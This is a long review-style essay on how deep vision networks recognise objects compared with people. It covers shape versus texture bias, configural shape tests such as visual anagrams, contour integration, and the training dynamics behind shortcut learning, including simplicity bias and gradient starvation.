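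Their best evidence for the structure view comes from such an experiment. Hummel and Stankiewicz (1996) taught people to identify figures made of connected lines, then showed them two kinds of altered figure. In one, a single line had moved so that it joined its neighbour from below instead of from above. In the other, two lines had moved, which changed more pixels but left all such relations unchanged. People often mistook the second kind for the original but rarely mistook the first. Networks that Malhotra's team trained on the same figures confused both kinds with the original, even after explicit training on the relations. This is a problem for the training view, because the networks had received the experience they seemed to lack.

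Many of the published commentaries replied that these were failures only of current networks. Wichmann and colleagues saw no evidence that new architectures, data and training could not overcome at least some of them. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues answered that they had never proposed abandoning deep networks and had recommended modifying them as one of four approaches. The two sides differ here mainly in their expectations. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues expect that representing relations may need major changes to the architecture, while several of their critics expect more from new data and tasks.

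Researchers disagreed more sharply about models that cannot process photographs. Hummel and Biederman's network JIM (1992), which implements recognition by components, accounts for people's sensitivity to relations but recognises only simple line drawings. Spratling wrote that models which cannot be scaled up to images are not worth evaluating, and Love and Mok dismissed "toy models". Bowers and colleagues replied that a scientific model exists to explain findings, and that recognising photographs is "a perk, not a barrier to entry". Their reply is persuasive about psychology, but the critics have the better argument about machine vision. Line drawings contain hardly any texture to exploit, so JIM's success without texture shortcuts does not show that the same approach would work on a street scene.

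In *Going after the bigger picture*, Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defended large networks as a general framework for psychology. They also cited Kubilius and colleagues (2016), who had reported that networks trained on ImageNet were sensitive to many of the edge properties in Biederman's theory, although nobody had built those properties in. Bowers and colleagues found this surprising, then replicated it in unpublished work. At least some of the structure Biederman described can apparently be learned from labelled photographs.

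The structure view has to be a claim about what networks learn, not what they can represent, since, as Wichmann and Geirhos note, a large enough network can in theory represent any mapping from images to answers. An ordinary network that learned from images alone and distinguished the altered relations in figures it had never seen would refute the claim that engineers must build the structure in. If researchers then found a description of parts inside that network, Marr would still have been right that recognition requires one.

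### The points in dispute

Researchers disagree about what current networks compute. Wichmann and colleagues report that some recent networks prefer shape to texture about as strongly as people do. Bowers and colleagues object that a network can respond to shape by using small pieces of outline and still ignore configural shape, the overall arrangement of the parts.

They also disagree about whether training must prefer easy cues. Love and Mok cited a method from Dagaev and colleagues (2023) that uses a small network to identify the images it can classify, then gives those images less weight when training a larger network. Bowers and colleagues answered that this fails when nearly every image contains the shortcut, or when only a large network can find it. Changing the loss function may not be enough either, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that shortcut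 learning persisted under two alternatives.

Human vision may be a counterexample to the claim that heuristics are unavoidable. Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no tiny change to a picture of bananas could make a person see a crocodile. If they are right, human vision avoids that failure, even if it relies on heuristics of its own.

The last dispute is about how many errors each remedy removes, and the parties often count different errors. Defenders of scale can cite results on distorted photographs, while Bowers and colleagues can cite results on line figures and unfamiliar objects. A remedy for one failure can also leave a network weak elsewhere. Wichmann and Geirhos note that training on adversarial examples makes networks harder to fool, but that these networks do particularly badly on rotated and low-contrast images.

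## Whether trained networks recognise whole shapes or add up local cues

To test whether trained networks merely add up separate local patterns, researchers have changed an object's texture, outline or arrangement of parts while keeping the rest the same. The early results seemed to contradict each other, mainly because "shape" can mean either the course of an edge over a short distance, such as the curve of a beak, or the configural shape of the whole object.

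### A network that can only add

In 2019 Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built BagNet, a convolutional network that has no access to arrangement beyond a small patch. It gives each patch p of an image x a score e for every class c, and then averages the scores over all P patches:

S_c(x) = (1/P) Σ e_c(x_p)

The formula does not depend on where a patch lies, so a dog's ear adds as much to "dog" beneath the paws as on the head. The name comes from an older way of sorting documents, which treated a text as a bag of words and ignored word order.

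BagNet included the right class in its top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet's test images when it used patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the area of a photograph at the usual size. The figure was about 80% with patches of 17 by 17 pixels and about 70% with 9 by 9. AlexNet, which could combine evidence from the whole picture, had scored 83.6% on the same measure.

BagNet's score shows that most ImageNet photographs can be classified without looking at a whole object. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) concluded from such results that texture alone could in principle be enough for the task ("CNN" is short for convolutional network). But these results don't show whether a network that can use the whole shape does so.

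### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Bethge and their colleagues tested this with cue-conflict images, which pair one object's shape with another's texture. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes a cat with cracked grey elephant skin, a bear made of aluminium cans and an aeroplane filled with clock faces. Human volunteers and four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet labelled hundreds of these images.

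The usual score is the shape bias. As Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, in *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations*, explain, it counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of about 96%. The four networks ranged from 17% to 43%, so all of them followed texture more often than shape.

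A network's shape bias can rise even if it recognises no more shapes than before, because the score leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose a network sees 1,000 of these images and names the shape's class 150 times, the texture's class 350 times and something else 500 times. Its shape bias is 150/500, or 30%. If retraining then makes it worse at using texture, it might still name the shape 150 times but name the texture only 50 times and give an unrelated answer to the other 800 images. Its shape bias would then be 150/200, or 75%.

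A low shape bias means that a network usually classified images by texture when texture and shape indicated different objects, a conflict that almost never occurs in real photographs. It doesn't establish that the network can't recognise shape.

### Silhouettes and scrambled parts

A plain silhouette has no texture to compete with its shape. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, had already reported that convolutional networks trained on ordinary photographs were good at shape. The networks accounted for people's judgements of shape on several standard sets of pictures where most earlier models had failed, and they detected minute differences between shapes. They also named about 40% of silhouettes correctly, according to *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*.

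Two years later, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker et al., 2018) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Baker and colleagues showed VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, 40 silhouettes filled with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. The network's first answer matched the shape for only 5 of them. On average, it ranked the correct class for the shape 209th out of 1,000, compared with about 500th by chance, so shape had some influence, but little. Shape had more influence for tools and other rigid objects than for animals. The networks also did badly on photographs of glass ornaments, which people recognise readily, and could not name simple outline drawings at all.

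Both groups could be right if the networks used short stretches of edge and ignored how the stretches fit together. Baker and colleagues tested this with silhouettes that the network had already named correctly. In one version they moved the parts around, which ruined the overall shape but kept most of the local edges. This disrupted people's recognition much more than the network's. In the other version they kept the overall shape but made small changes all along the contour. People had no difficulty recognising these pictures, but the network failed.

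A network that adds up local edge cues would behave this way. But the choice of pictures may exaggerate the effect. A silhouette that a network classifies correctly before scrambling probably has a distinctive piece, such as a beak or handle, that survives the scrambling.

James Elder and Nicholas Baker followed this up with a milder kind of scrambling, in pictures they called "Frankensteins" (York University, 2022). They cut an animal's silhouette across the middle, flipped the lower half left to right and rejoined the halves, so that a bear's legs might face one way and its head the other. The change confused people but made little difference to the networks, including some that engineers had modified to resemble the brain more closely. The method is limited because a symmetrical shape looks the same after the flip, and a black silhouette hides many of the details that would show that something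 is wrong.

There is also a more mathematical way to separate coarse shape from fine. Going once round an outline, one can write the position at each point t, from 0 to 1, as a sum of waves:

z(t) = Σ c_k e^(2πikt)

Here z is a complex number that holds both coordinates. The low-frequency terms, with k close to zero, give the broad form, and those with large positive or negative k add the small bumps. Baker, Wilder and Elder (2024), in *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks*, note that people are much more sensitive than ImageNet-trained networks to the low frequencies. This fits the scrambling results. It is also compatible with the findings of Kubilius and colleagues, because a network can be very sensitive to small changes in an edge while missing the form it encloses.

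### Removing one cue at a time

By this point, "texture" had come to mean any local cue. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Tom Burgert and colleagues object to the forced choice between two cues. They also found three faults in how the cue-conflict test worked in practice.

The textures also contained shapes. An aeroplane covered in clock faces, for example, includes the round outlines of clocks, so a network that answers "clock" may be going by shape. The texture also filled the background, which gave it an advantage with any network that pools evidence from across the picture. The volunteers chose their answers from silhouette icons of the classes, which may have biased them towards shape when they were unsure.

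Burgert's team removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy as a share of accuracy on the untouched images. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose from a list of written names. The team suppressed texture with a filter that smooths away fine detail but spares strong edges. They suppressed global shape by cutting the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They removed colour by converting the picture to grey.

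With basic training, ResNet-50, a common convolutional network with 50 layers, kept 80% of its accuracy without the texture, 83% with the nine large tiles shuffled, and 28% with the 36 small tiles shuffled. People also found the small tiles hardest, but they kept 76%. On this evidence, the standard network relies mostly on local shape, and texture matters much less than it seemed to in tests with cue-conflict images.

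I think the first half of that conclusion is safer than the second, because the treatments differed in strength. By the team's measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in an image, while shuffling into a 6 by 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. A network that depended equally on texture and shape would therefore lose more from the shuffling. The 6 by 6 grid also adds more false edges than a 3 by 3 grid, because it has ten internal lines instead of four.

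A recogniser that added up evidence from each tile separately would lose no accuracy when the tiles were shuffled. ResNet-50 lost fairly little with tiles about 75 pixels wide, so it seems to have needed little information about how pieces of that size were arranged. It lost far more with tiles about 37 pixels wide. If ResNet-50 does add up local cues, many of them must be larger than the patches BagNet uses, more like a whole ear or wheel than a scrap of fur.

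Some of this reliance comes from training rather than architecture. When trained with a modern recipe, the same ResNet-50 architecture kept 62% of its accuracy under the fine shuffle, and ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network, kept 65%. Other designs, such as EfficientNet and MobileNet, still relied heavily on local shape. The main cue also varied with the subject matter, as networks for medical images relied most on colour and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

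But a high score on the shuffled pictures means only that a recogniser can manage without the arrangement. People can do that, and BagNet was designed to do it. Removing cues does not measure whether a recogniser can also use the arrangement when it is there.

### The same pieces, two objects

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, devised a test that a model cannot pass by adding up evidence from separate pieces of an image. A visual anagram is a pair of pictures made of the same 16 square tiles, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other.

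The team made the pairs with an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a written description. At each step, the generator estimated the noise twice, once for the picture as it stood, with the description "wolf", and once for the picture with its tiles rearranged, with the description "elephant". The program then moved the second estimate's tiles back to their original places, combined the two estimates and used the result to remove a little noise from the picture. After many steps, the picture matched "wolf" in its original arrangement and "elephant" when its tiles were rearranged.

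The configural shape score is the share of the N pairs in which a network names both pictures correctly:

CSS = (pairs with both pictures right) / N

There are nine categories, so guessing gets both pictures right 1/9 × 1/9 of the time, or about 1.2%. A network that used only the tiles, each on its own, would score zero, because it would have to give the same answer to both pictures and could never get both right.

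Joint scoring makes this a hard test. A network that scored 24% could still name up to 62% of the individual pictures correctly, if it got exactly one right in every pair it failed. Its low score would mean it seldom changed its answer correctly when the tiles moved.

There is one loophole. Where two tiles meet, their edges may form a new local pattern, and a network might recognise the wolf from those seams without taking in the wolf. Doshi and colleagues used BagNet as a check, since its small patches straddle the seams. It scored near chance. (The check also covers a small flaw in the method. The standard crop trims 16 pixels from each side of the picture, so the two versions no longer contain exactly the same pixels when they reach the network.)

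The team tested 86 trained networks, and their scores ranged from almost zero to nearly human level. High accuracy on ImageNet did not guarantee a high score, as three vision transformers show.

| Network | How it learned | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | from class labels | 76.35% | 23.61% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | by matching images to text | 74.96% | 77.78% |
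| DINOv2-B/14 | from images alone, without labels | 84.1% | 61.11% |

The first two have the same basic design and nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their configural scores differ by 54 points. The percentages are consistent with a set of 72 pairs, one for each ordered combination of two different categories, so the gap is 39 pairs, too large to be plausibly explained by chance. SigLIP and DINOv2 differ by 12 pairs, so their ranking is less certain.

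These results also confirm the worry about shape bias as a ratio. Doshi and colleagues tested training on restyled images, training on adversarial examples, and silencing all but the most active units in each layer. Each technique raised the shape bias considerably but barely changed the configural score. Across all the networks, the two measures correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Many networks that looked more human on the cue-conflict test had become worse at using texture, or better at using pieces of outline, without getting any better at recognising whole shapes.

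### What happens when distant patches cannot communicate

A high configural score doesn't show how a network takes in the arrangement. In a vision transformer, patches exchange information only through attention, the weighted mixing in each layer. Experimenters can therefore investigate directly by blocking some of these exchanges and seeing how this affects the answer.

Doshi and colleagues did this to DINOv2, which divides a picture into a 16 by 16 grid of patches. In one condition, each patch in a chosen layer could draw only on patches one or two steps away, and in the other, only on patches further away. They did not restrict the network's summary of the whole image, an extra list of numbers that combines information from every patch.

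Restricting each patch's attention to its neighbours severely lowered the configural score, most of all in the middle layers. Restricting it to distant patches barely changed the score. In the label-trained ViT-B/16, restricting attention to near neighbours disrupted the summary less. That network could exchange information across the whole picture in every layer, but it had apparently learned to depend on this less.

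This is good evidence that DINOv2 does not simply add up independent contributions from each patch, because what one patch contributes depends on the rest of the picture. But "long-range" is relative here, since two steps cover 28 pixels and a tile in an anagram is 64 pixels wide before the crop. Some of the damage may therefore come from a failure to combine information within a single tile, with the arrangement of the tiles playing a smaller part.

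*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the mechanism. The researchers separated the part of each patch's numbers that records its position from the part that records its content, and followed both through the layers. In networks with high configural scores, the position part stayed intact into the deeper layers, while the content part absorbed information from distant parts of the image. When the researchers removed that distant influence from the middle layers, the scores collapsed. In this way, the numbers for a grey patch might come to represent "grey, beneath something like a trunk", although the researchers have not decoded the content that specifically.

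The follow-up also reports that convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on labels fail the test, even when they are as accurate on ordinary images as the networks that pass.

### Broken outlines

Anagrams keep much of the detail inside each object. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), at the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne (EPFL), removed almost all of it in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*. They compared 50 people with 1,038 networks on objects from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels. Each object appeared in full colour, as a complete outline, and as an outline broken into scattered fragments. The fragments were either short lines that pointed along the contour or round dots, which mark where the contour runs but not its direction.

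People and networks were perfect on the colour pictures. On the fragments, people scored between roughly 20% and 80%, depending on how much of the outline was left, and guessing would give about 8%. Most of the networks scored only slightly above chance at every level of fragmentation, and all of them scored far below people. People and some of the networks did better with lines than with dots, which suggests that those networks make some use of the direction of edges.

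An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, gave a more optimistic account of a few networks, finding that those trained on several billion images began to approach human performance. Its title presents joining up contours as the basis of human-like vision. But the later paper found that networks' ability to join contours seemed unrelated to how well they recognise objects overall, and it raises the possibility that the two might be distinct processes in people too.

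The experiment shows that a network can have perfect accuracy on colour photographs and still fail almost completely when only parts of the outline remain. But the fragments test more than configural shape, because some of the networks struggled even with the complete outlines. If a network cannot name an unbroken line drawing of a banana, its failure on a broken one doesn't show whether it can join the pieces. Outline drawings are also rare in collections of photographs, whereas people have seen plenty of them.

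### The study of more than 200 networks

Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published the most recent large comparison in *iScience* in September 2026. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks with many different designs and training methods, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026).

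Some pictures were solid black silhouettes, which keep only the overall shape. Others showed only a surface, such as fur, with no recognisable outline. Others were filled with many small copies of objects packed side by side, which preserved the details inside each object but destroyed the usual single outline. This design avoids the forced choice of the cue-conflict test and treats internal detail and texture as separate cues.

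The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. None reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions.

Some of the coverage claimed more than the experiment can support. The summary attached to *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) calls the gap "structural, not fixable", but the article itself lists three possible fixes: networks with a separate pathway for global shape, training on synthetic images or three-dimensional models that teach shape before texture, and a loss that penalises errors on pictures that contain only shape. Voss also writes that the fault is not a matter of data, and later that it probably lies in how networks are trained. ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* (2026) more cautiously limits the conclusion to current models.

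A survey of existing networks can't show more than that, since all 200 may share a cause that engineers could change. Many published networks are also variants of a few designs and were trained on the same few datasets, so 200 of them provide much less evidence than 200 independent attempts would.

Every network fell behind people on silhouettes, although the best ones came close to people on anagrams. The tiles of an anagram contain painted strokes that can show an eye or the fold of a leg as well as the outer edge, while a silhouette shows only the outer edge. A network could therefore be good at relating the parts inside an object and still be poor at recognising a silhouette. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that many tests of shape have concentrated on the outer edge, although shading, attached shadows and internal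 contours also carry information about shape, especially from unusual angles. To address this, it used 120,000 images of three-dimensional models, each with a substituted texture and seen from many viewpoints.

### Which networks are close to a sum

BagNet adds up local cues by construction. Among other networks, convolutional networks trained on labelled images in the ordinary way, such as VGG-19 and the basic ResNet-50, come closest to doing the same. Scrambling the parts of a silhouette, or the large tiles of a photograph, affects them surprisingly little. But they fit this description only if local cues can be up to about a third of the picture's width and can include pieces of outline as well as texture, so calling them "biased towards texture" was too narrow.

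Vision transformers trained on labels are closer to this group than their design suggests. ViT-B/16 named both pictures in fewer than a quarter of the anagrams. That is still far above zero, the score a strict sum of tiles would get, so the model makes some use of arrangement.

The testable version of the heuristics hypothesis, that each local pattern contributes independently to the answer, is false for DINOv2, SigLIP and the similar EVA-CLIP. Their answers change correctly when the same pieces form a different object, and in DINOv2 this depends on passing information between distant parts of the image. These networks were trained by gradient descent, so gradient descent does not always produce a network that adds up local cues.

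These networks could still be using heuristics. A rule such as "a long curve hanging between two large flaps means elephant" uses the arrangement of parts, but it is still a rule of thumb, and a curtain draped the right way could satisfy it. The anagrams cannot show whether a network uses many such rules or has inferred the animal's three-dimensional form.

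## Why training favours the easiest predictive cue

Many networks trained by gradient descent rely on local cues, though DINOv2 and SigLIP did not. Part of the reason is that each training step changes a weight in proportion to how steeply the loss falls as that weight changes. A cue with large values in the image therefore gains influence quickly, even if another cue is right more often.

### One training step, worked through

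Suppose a classifier has to tell cows, with the label y = +1, from camels, with the label −1. Its shape feature x_s always equals the label. Its background feature x_b is +4 for grass and −4 for sand, and its sign agrees with the label in 95% of the training images. The value 4 reflects the fact that a background usually fills more of the picture than the animal does. The classifier computes a score

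s = w_s x_s + w_b x_b

and answers "cow" if the score is positive. The logistic loss for one image, log(1 + e^(−ys)), is the −log p penalty written for two classes. A step of size h changes the weight of a feature x by

h × average of [y x / (1 + e^(ys))]

The fraction 1/(1 + e^(ys)) is the image's pull on the weights. It is close to 1 for an image that the classifier gets badly wrong and close to 0 for one that it gets confidently right. With both weights at zero, every image has a pull of ½. The first step therefore gives

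w_s = h × ½ × 1 = 0.5h

w_b = h × ½ × (0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 4) = 1.8h

A cow on grass now scores 0.5h + 4 × 1.8h = 7.7h, so the classifier correctly calls it a cow. A cow on sand scores 0.5h − 7.2h = −6.7h, so the classifier calls it a camel. The classifier reaches 95% training accuracy by relying mainly on the background, although shape would have been right every time.

If training continues, the usual images affect the weights less because the classifier already gets them right, while the unusual ones keep nearly all of their effect. After roughly 230 steps of size 0.1, the classifier starts to classify cows on sand correctly. By then the background weight has begun to fall. It eventually settles near 0.37 while the shape weight grows without limit, so the background's share of the decision shrinks towards zero.

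This agrees with a general result. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, cite proofs that linear networks approach the maximum-margin solution when a straight boundary can separate the classes. That solution keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training image. To find it, one looks for the smallest weights, measured by w_s² + w_b², that give every image a score of at least 1 on the correct side:

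w_s + 4w_b ≥ 1 (usual background)

w_s − 4w_b ≥ 1 (unusual background)

Adding the two lines gives w_s ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is w_s = 1 and w_b = 0. Here the shortcut comes from stopping training early and is absent from the optimum.

The 5% of exceptions make this possible. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, only the first condition would remain, and the smallest weights satisfying it would be w_s = 1/17 and w_b = 4/17. The background would supply 16/17 of every score, and the model would classify a cow on sand as a camel however long it trained.

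### Simplicity bias

A deep network differs from this classifier in ways that can keep it relying on the shortcut. It receives pixels instead of a ready-made shape feature, so it has to build one over several layers. It also has enough weights to memorise the exceptions, which lets it bring the loss close to zero without using shape. Even when training maximises a margin, that margin may be between the network's internal representations of the images, which can be far apart while the decision boundary runs very close to the images themselves.

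Shah and colleagues studied this with artificial data in which they could say exactly how simple each cue was. They defined simplicity as the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that cue alone. The simplest cue needs only one threshold. In more complex cues, the two classes alternate in five or seven bands, so the boundary needs four or six pieces. To find out which cues a trained network used, they shuffled one cue's values among the test examples and left the other cues unchanged.

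When every cue predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the simplest one. Shuffling all the complex cues left their answers unchanged, while shuffling the simple cue reduced them to guessing. This held even with 249 complex cues and one simple one. The networks could learn the complex cues, since they reached 100% accuracy with them once the team removed the simple cue.

In the more surprising experiment, the simple cue was right only 95% of the time, while the complex cues were always right. Six small networks still relied on the simple cue alone. They scored 94 to 95% on new examples but 98 to almost 100% on the training examples, so they must have fitted most of the exceptions without the complex cues, probably by memorising them. The exceptions force the classifier in the two-cue example to use shape, but they did not lead these networks to use the complex cues.

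Shah and colleagues also stacked small pictures, with a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, classified the stacks by the digit, and swapping the photographs had almost no effect on the scores. Preferring the digit is reasonable, since GoogLeNet reached only 95.4% on the photographs alone, but a network that used both cues sensibly would be less confident when they conflicted.

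Shah and colleagues proved that training networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the artificial data produces this bias. Morwani, Batra and colleagues later defined and analysed it more rigorously in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023). The experiments with deeper networks are evidence of a strong tendency, but they don't prove that it is universal. Shah and colleagues tried many learning rates, batch sizes and other settings without removing the bias, though they note that removing it may still be possible.

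### Gradient starvation

The pull of each image helps explain why a network stops learning other cues. An image with a score of 5 on the correct side has a pull of 1/(1 + e^5), or about 0.007, compared with 0.5 at the start. Once an easy cue has given most images such scores, they contribute almost nothing to learning anything else. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described it in the case where common features slow the learning of rare ones.

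*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal account. If s_i measures the strength of feature i in the training data, and z_j* the trained network's response to feature j, then i starves j when

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

Making one feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other. The paper proves this for two features whose learning is linked, in a very wide network with two classes and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The result concerns the end of training, so more steps would not undo the effect. Weight decay can have a similar effect on the cow classifier because it stops the weights from growing towards the maximum-margin limit. A strong enough penalty keeps the weights close to the direction of the first step.

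In one small experiment, researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two interlocking groups of points. When this required a curved boundary, the network used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly, so that a straight boundary could just separate them, was enough to make the network use only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard ways of preventing overfitting did not bring back the curved boundary.

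The same paper also tests a more realistic case, in which ResNet-50 learned to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. The network classified 94.6% of test images correctly, but only 40.4% of those showing blond men. If starvation is the cause, keeping the network from becoming very confident should help, because the images would then continue to influence training more. The researchers added a penalty on scores far from a chosen value, and accuracy on blond men rose to 83.2%, while overall accuracy fell to 91.6%. They tuned four settings of the penalty for this task, so the size of the gain may not carry over to others. But the result supports the proposed mechanism and shows that the training images already contained the information needed to do better.

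The researchers borrow a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best move in every diagram with a red arrow. A network could get a perfect score on the book by learning either to follow the arrows or to play chess. They argue that learning to follow the arrows does no harm in itself, but that once a network has done so, training does nothing further to make it learn chess.

### Predictivity and availability

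Simplicity is only one thing that makes a cue easy to learn. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a cue's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In the cow example, shape is more predictive and the background is more available. A cue can be more available because it is larger, appears in several places or takes fewer computations to recover.

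Relying partly on a less predictive cue can be rational, because two imperfect cues together may be more accurate than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data, and counted as shortcut bias only the network's extra reliance on the more available cue. Linear models showed little bias. Adding one hidden layer with a nonlinear step, such as setting negative values to zero, produced it, and more layers increased it. When the less predictive cue was sufficiently more available, the networks preferred it.

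The researchers then tested ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on images that each held a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. It relied too much on the colour of the larger shape, even when the colour of the smaller one was the better guide. A similar bias appeared with pictures of land birds and water birds, where the bird itself was 99% predictive. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird, covering parts of the background or removing the background's colour all reduced this drop in accuracy.

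Hermann and colleagues call shortcut bias an "inevitable consequence" of nonlinear architectures. Their proof covers a very wide network with one hidden layer, and it relies on a simplified formula for the network and on data with little spread. Within those limits, the network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product

a × μ

where a is the cue's availability and μ rises with its predictivity. Suppose one cue is twice as available as another but right only 84% of the time (μ = 1), while the other is right 99.9% of the time (μ = 3). The products are 2 and 3, so the more predictive cue has the greater effect. If the first cue were four times as available, the products would be 4 and 3, and the shortcut would win. Even on this theory, then, availability can lose to predictivity. The proof also says little about how large the bias is, because the difference between the two cues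 appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure it uses.

Availability and predictivity can be hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports that when a shortcut agreed with the label more often, it also became more available by the paper's measure. An accidental cue that is nearly always right in the training images therefore has the advantage of being more available as well as more predictive.

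### How reliable the easy cue is, and when

Recent experiments have measured how the preference changes as exceptions become rarer. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid one of ten textures over each small photograph from ten classes. They varied how often the texture matched the class in training, then tested the networks on images where texture and class conflicted.

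In one version, they kept seven existing representations of the images fixed, including raw pixels and the outputs of DINOv2, and trained only a classifier on top. In the other, they trained two convolutional networks from scratch. The table gives the share of conflicting images that each kind of system classified by the object.

| Texture matches the class in training | Classifier on fixed representations | Whole network trained |
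|---|---|---|
| 10% of images (no better than chance) | 56.9% | 30.5% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 8.8% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 0% |

With fixed representations, exceptions in a quarter of the images preserved most of the accuracy, much as exceptions help the cow classifier. The same share of exceptions gave little protection to networks trained from scratch. The comparison is not quite fair, because most of the fixed representations came from networks that had already learned about objects. But this advantage also shows that the easy cue does less harm when a network has already learned the harder one.

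Early training on images with uninformative textures did not protect the networks for long. When Park and colleagues then trained them on images in which texture predicted the class very well, one pass cut accuracy on conflicting images from 30.5% to 4.7%, and after 48 passes it was zero. Blurring or otherwise degrading the early images did not help either if texture still predicted the class. These findings are more consistent with a tendency than a fixed rule, since the same architectures relied on texture almost never or almost always, depending on how well it predicted the class in the images they had seen most recently.

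How training samples the images may also affect whether a network learns the shortcut. Gradient descent can compute each step from the whole training set or from a small random batch. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, model both cases as a game. Each training image is a player that can push the weights towards either the shortcut or the intended feature, and its payoff is the drop in its own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread to other images. In this model, training on the whole set ends with every image pushing towards the shortcut, while the randomness of small batches lets the intended feature take over.

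The model assumes that the network already contains separate groups of units for the two features. Li and colleagues tested it on red and green handwritten digits whose colour matched the class 90% of the time. Accuracy on new images from the same source was 97.1% when each training step used the whole set and 98.1% when it used batches of 128. Colour alone would give 90%, so both networks had learned much about the digits. Small batches do not solve the problem in general, because Shah and colleagues also varied the batch size and their networks still ignored the complex cues. Li and colleagues also prove that any classifier that makes some errors has a shortcut, but they define "shortcut" so broadly that the classifier's own prediction counts as one.

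### Cues that people cannot see

The easiest cue can be one that no one would notice. Cameras and software leave faint traces in a photograph's pixels, for example through lens settings or JPEG compression. In *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues found that these traces correlate with particular subjects. Photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, because photographers stand further from the action. A network can learn to use these traces to predict the subject.

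To test this, the team recompressed ImageNet's training images in 22 ways and assigned one way to each class. They varied the share of images that received their class's compression instead of a random one, and trained a ResNet-50 on each version. The larger the share, the more easily compression disturbed the network's recognition of objects. Networks trained with a large share also did worse on ordinary test images, but better on test images compressed in the same pattern. They also became more sensitive to traces of other image processing, such as resizing, which the team had not linked to any class.

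The natural links in ImageNet are much weaker. Compression and class score only 0.047 in the standard collection, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). A network trained on that collection picked up the traces in its early layers but partly discarded them in later ones, whereas one trained with strong links kept them to the end. To be kept, a cue therefore had to predict the label as well as be easy to detect. The DINO networks, which learn without labels, were less sensitive to the traces but still affected, because the traces help them recognise two crops as parts of the same photograph.

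Camera traces have nothing to do with the object, but other invisible patterns may be more closely connected to it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small deliberate change to the image can destroy or reverse that correlation. They suspected that adversarial examples work by altering useful but non-robust features.

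For their test, the team slightly altered a picture of, say, a dog until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", although it still looked like a dog to a person. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small photographs) | Restricted ImageNet |
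|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a class fixed by the original one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. With random classes, a little information from the visible features can leak into the new labels, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. But when every dog is relabelled "cat", a network that learned from the visible animal would call ordinary dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. The network's accuracy was 43.7%, where guessing gives 10%, so it must have learned from the tiny alterations.

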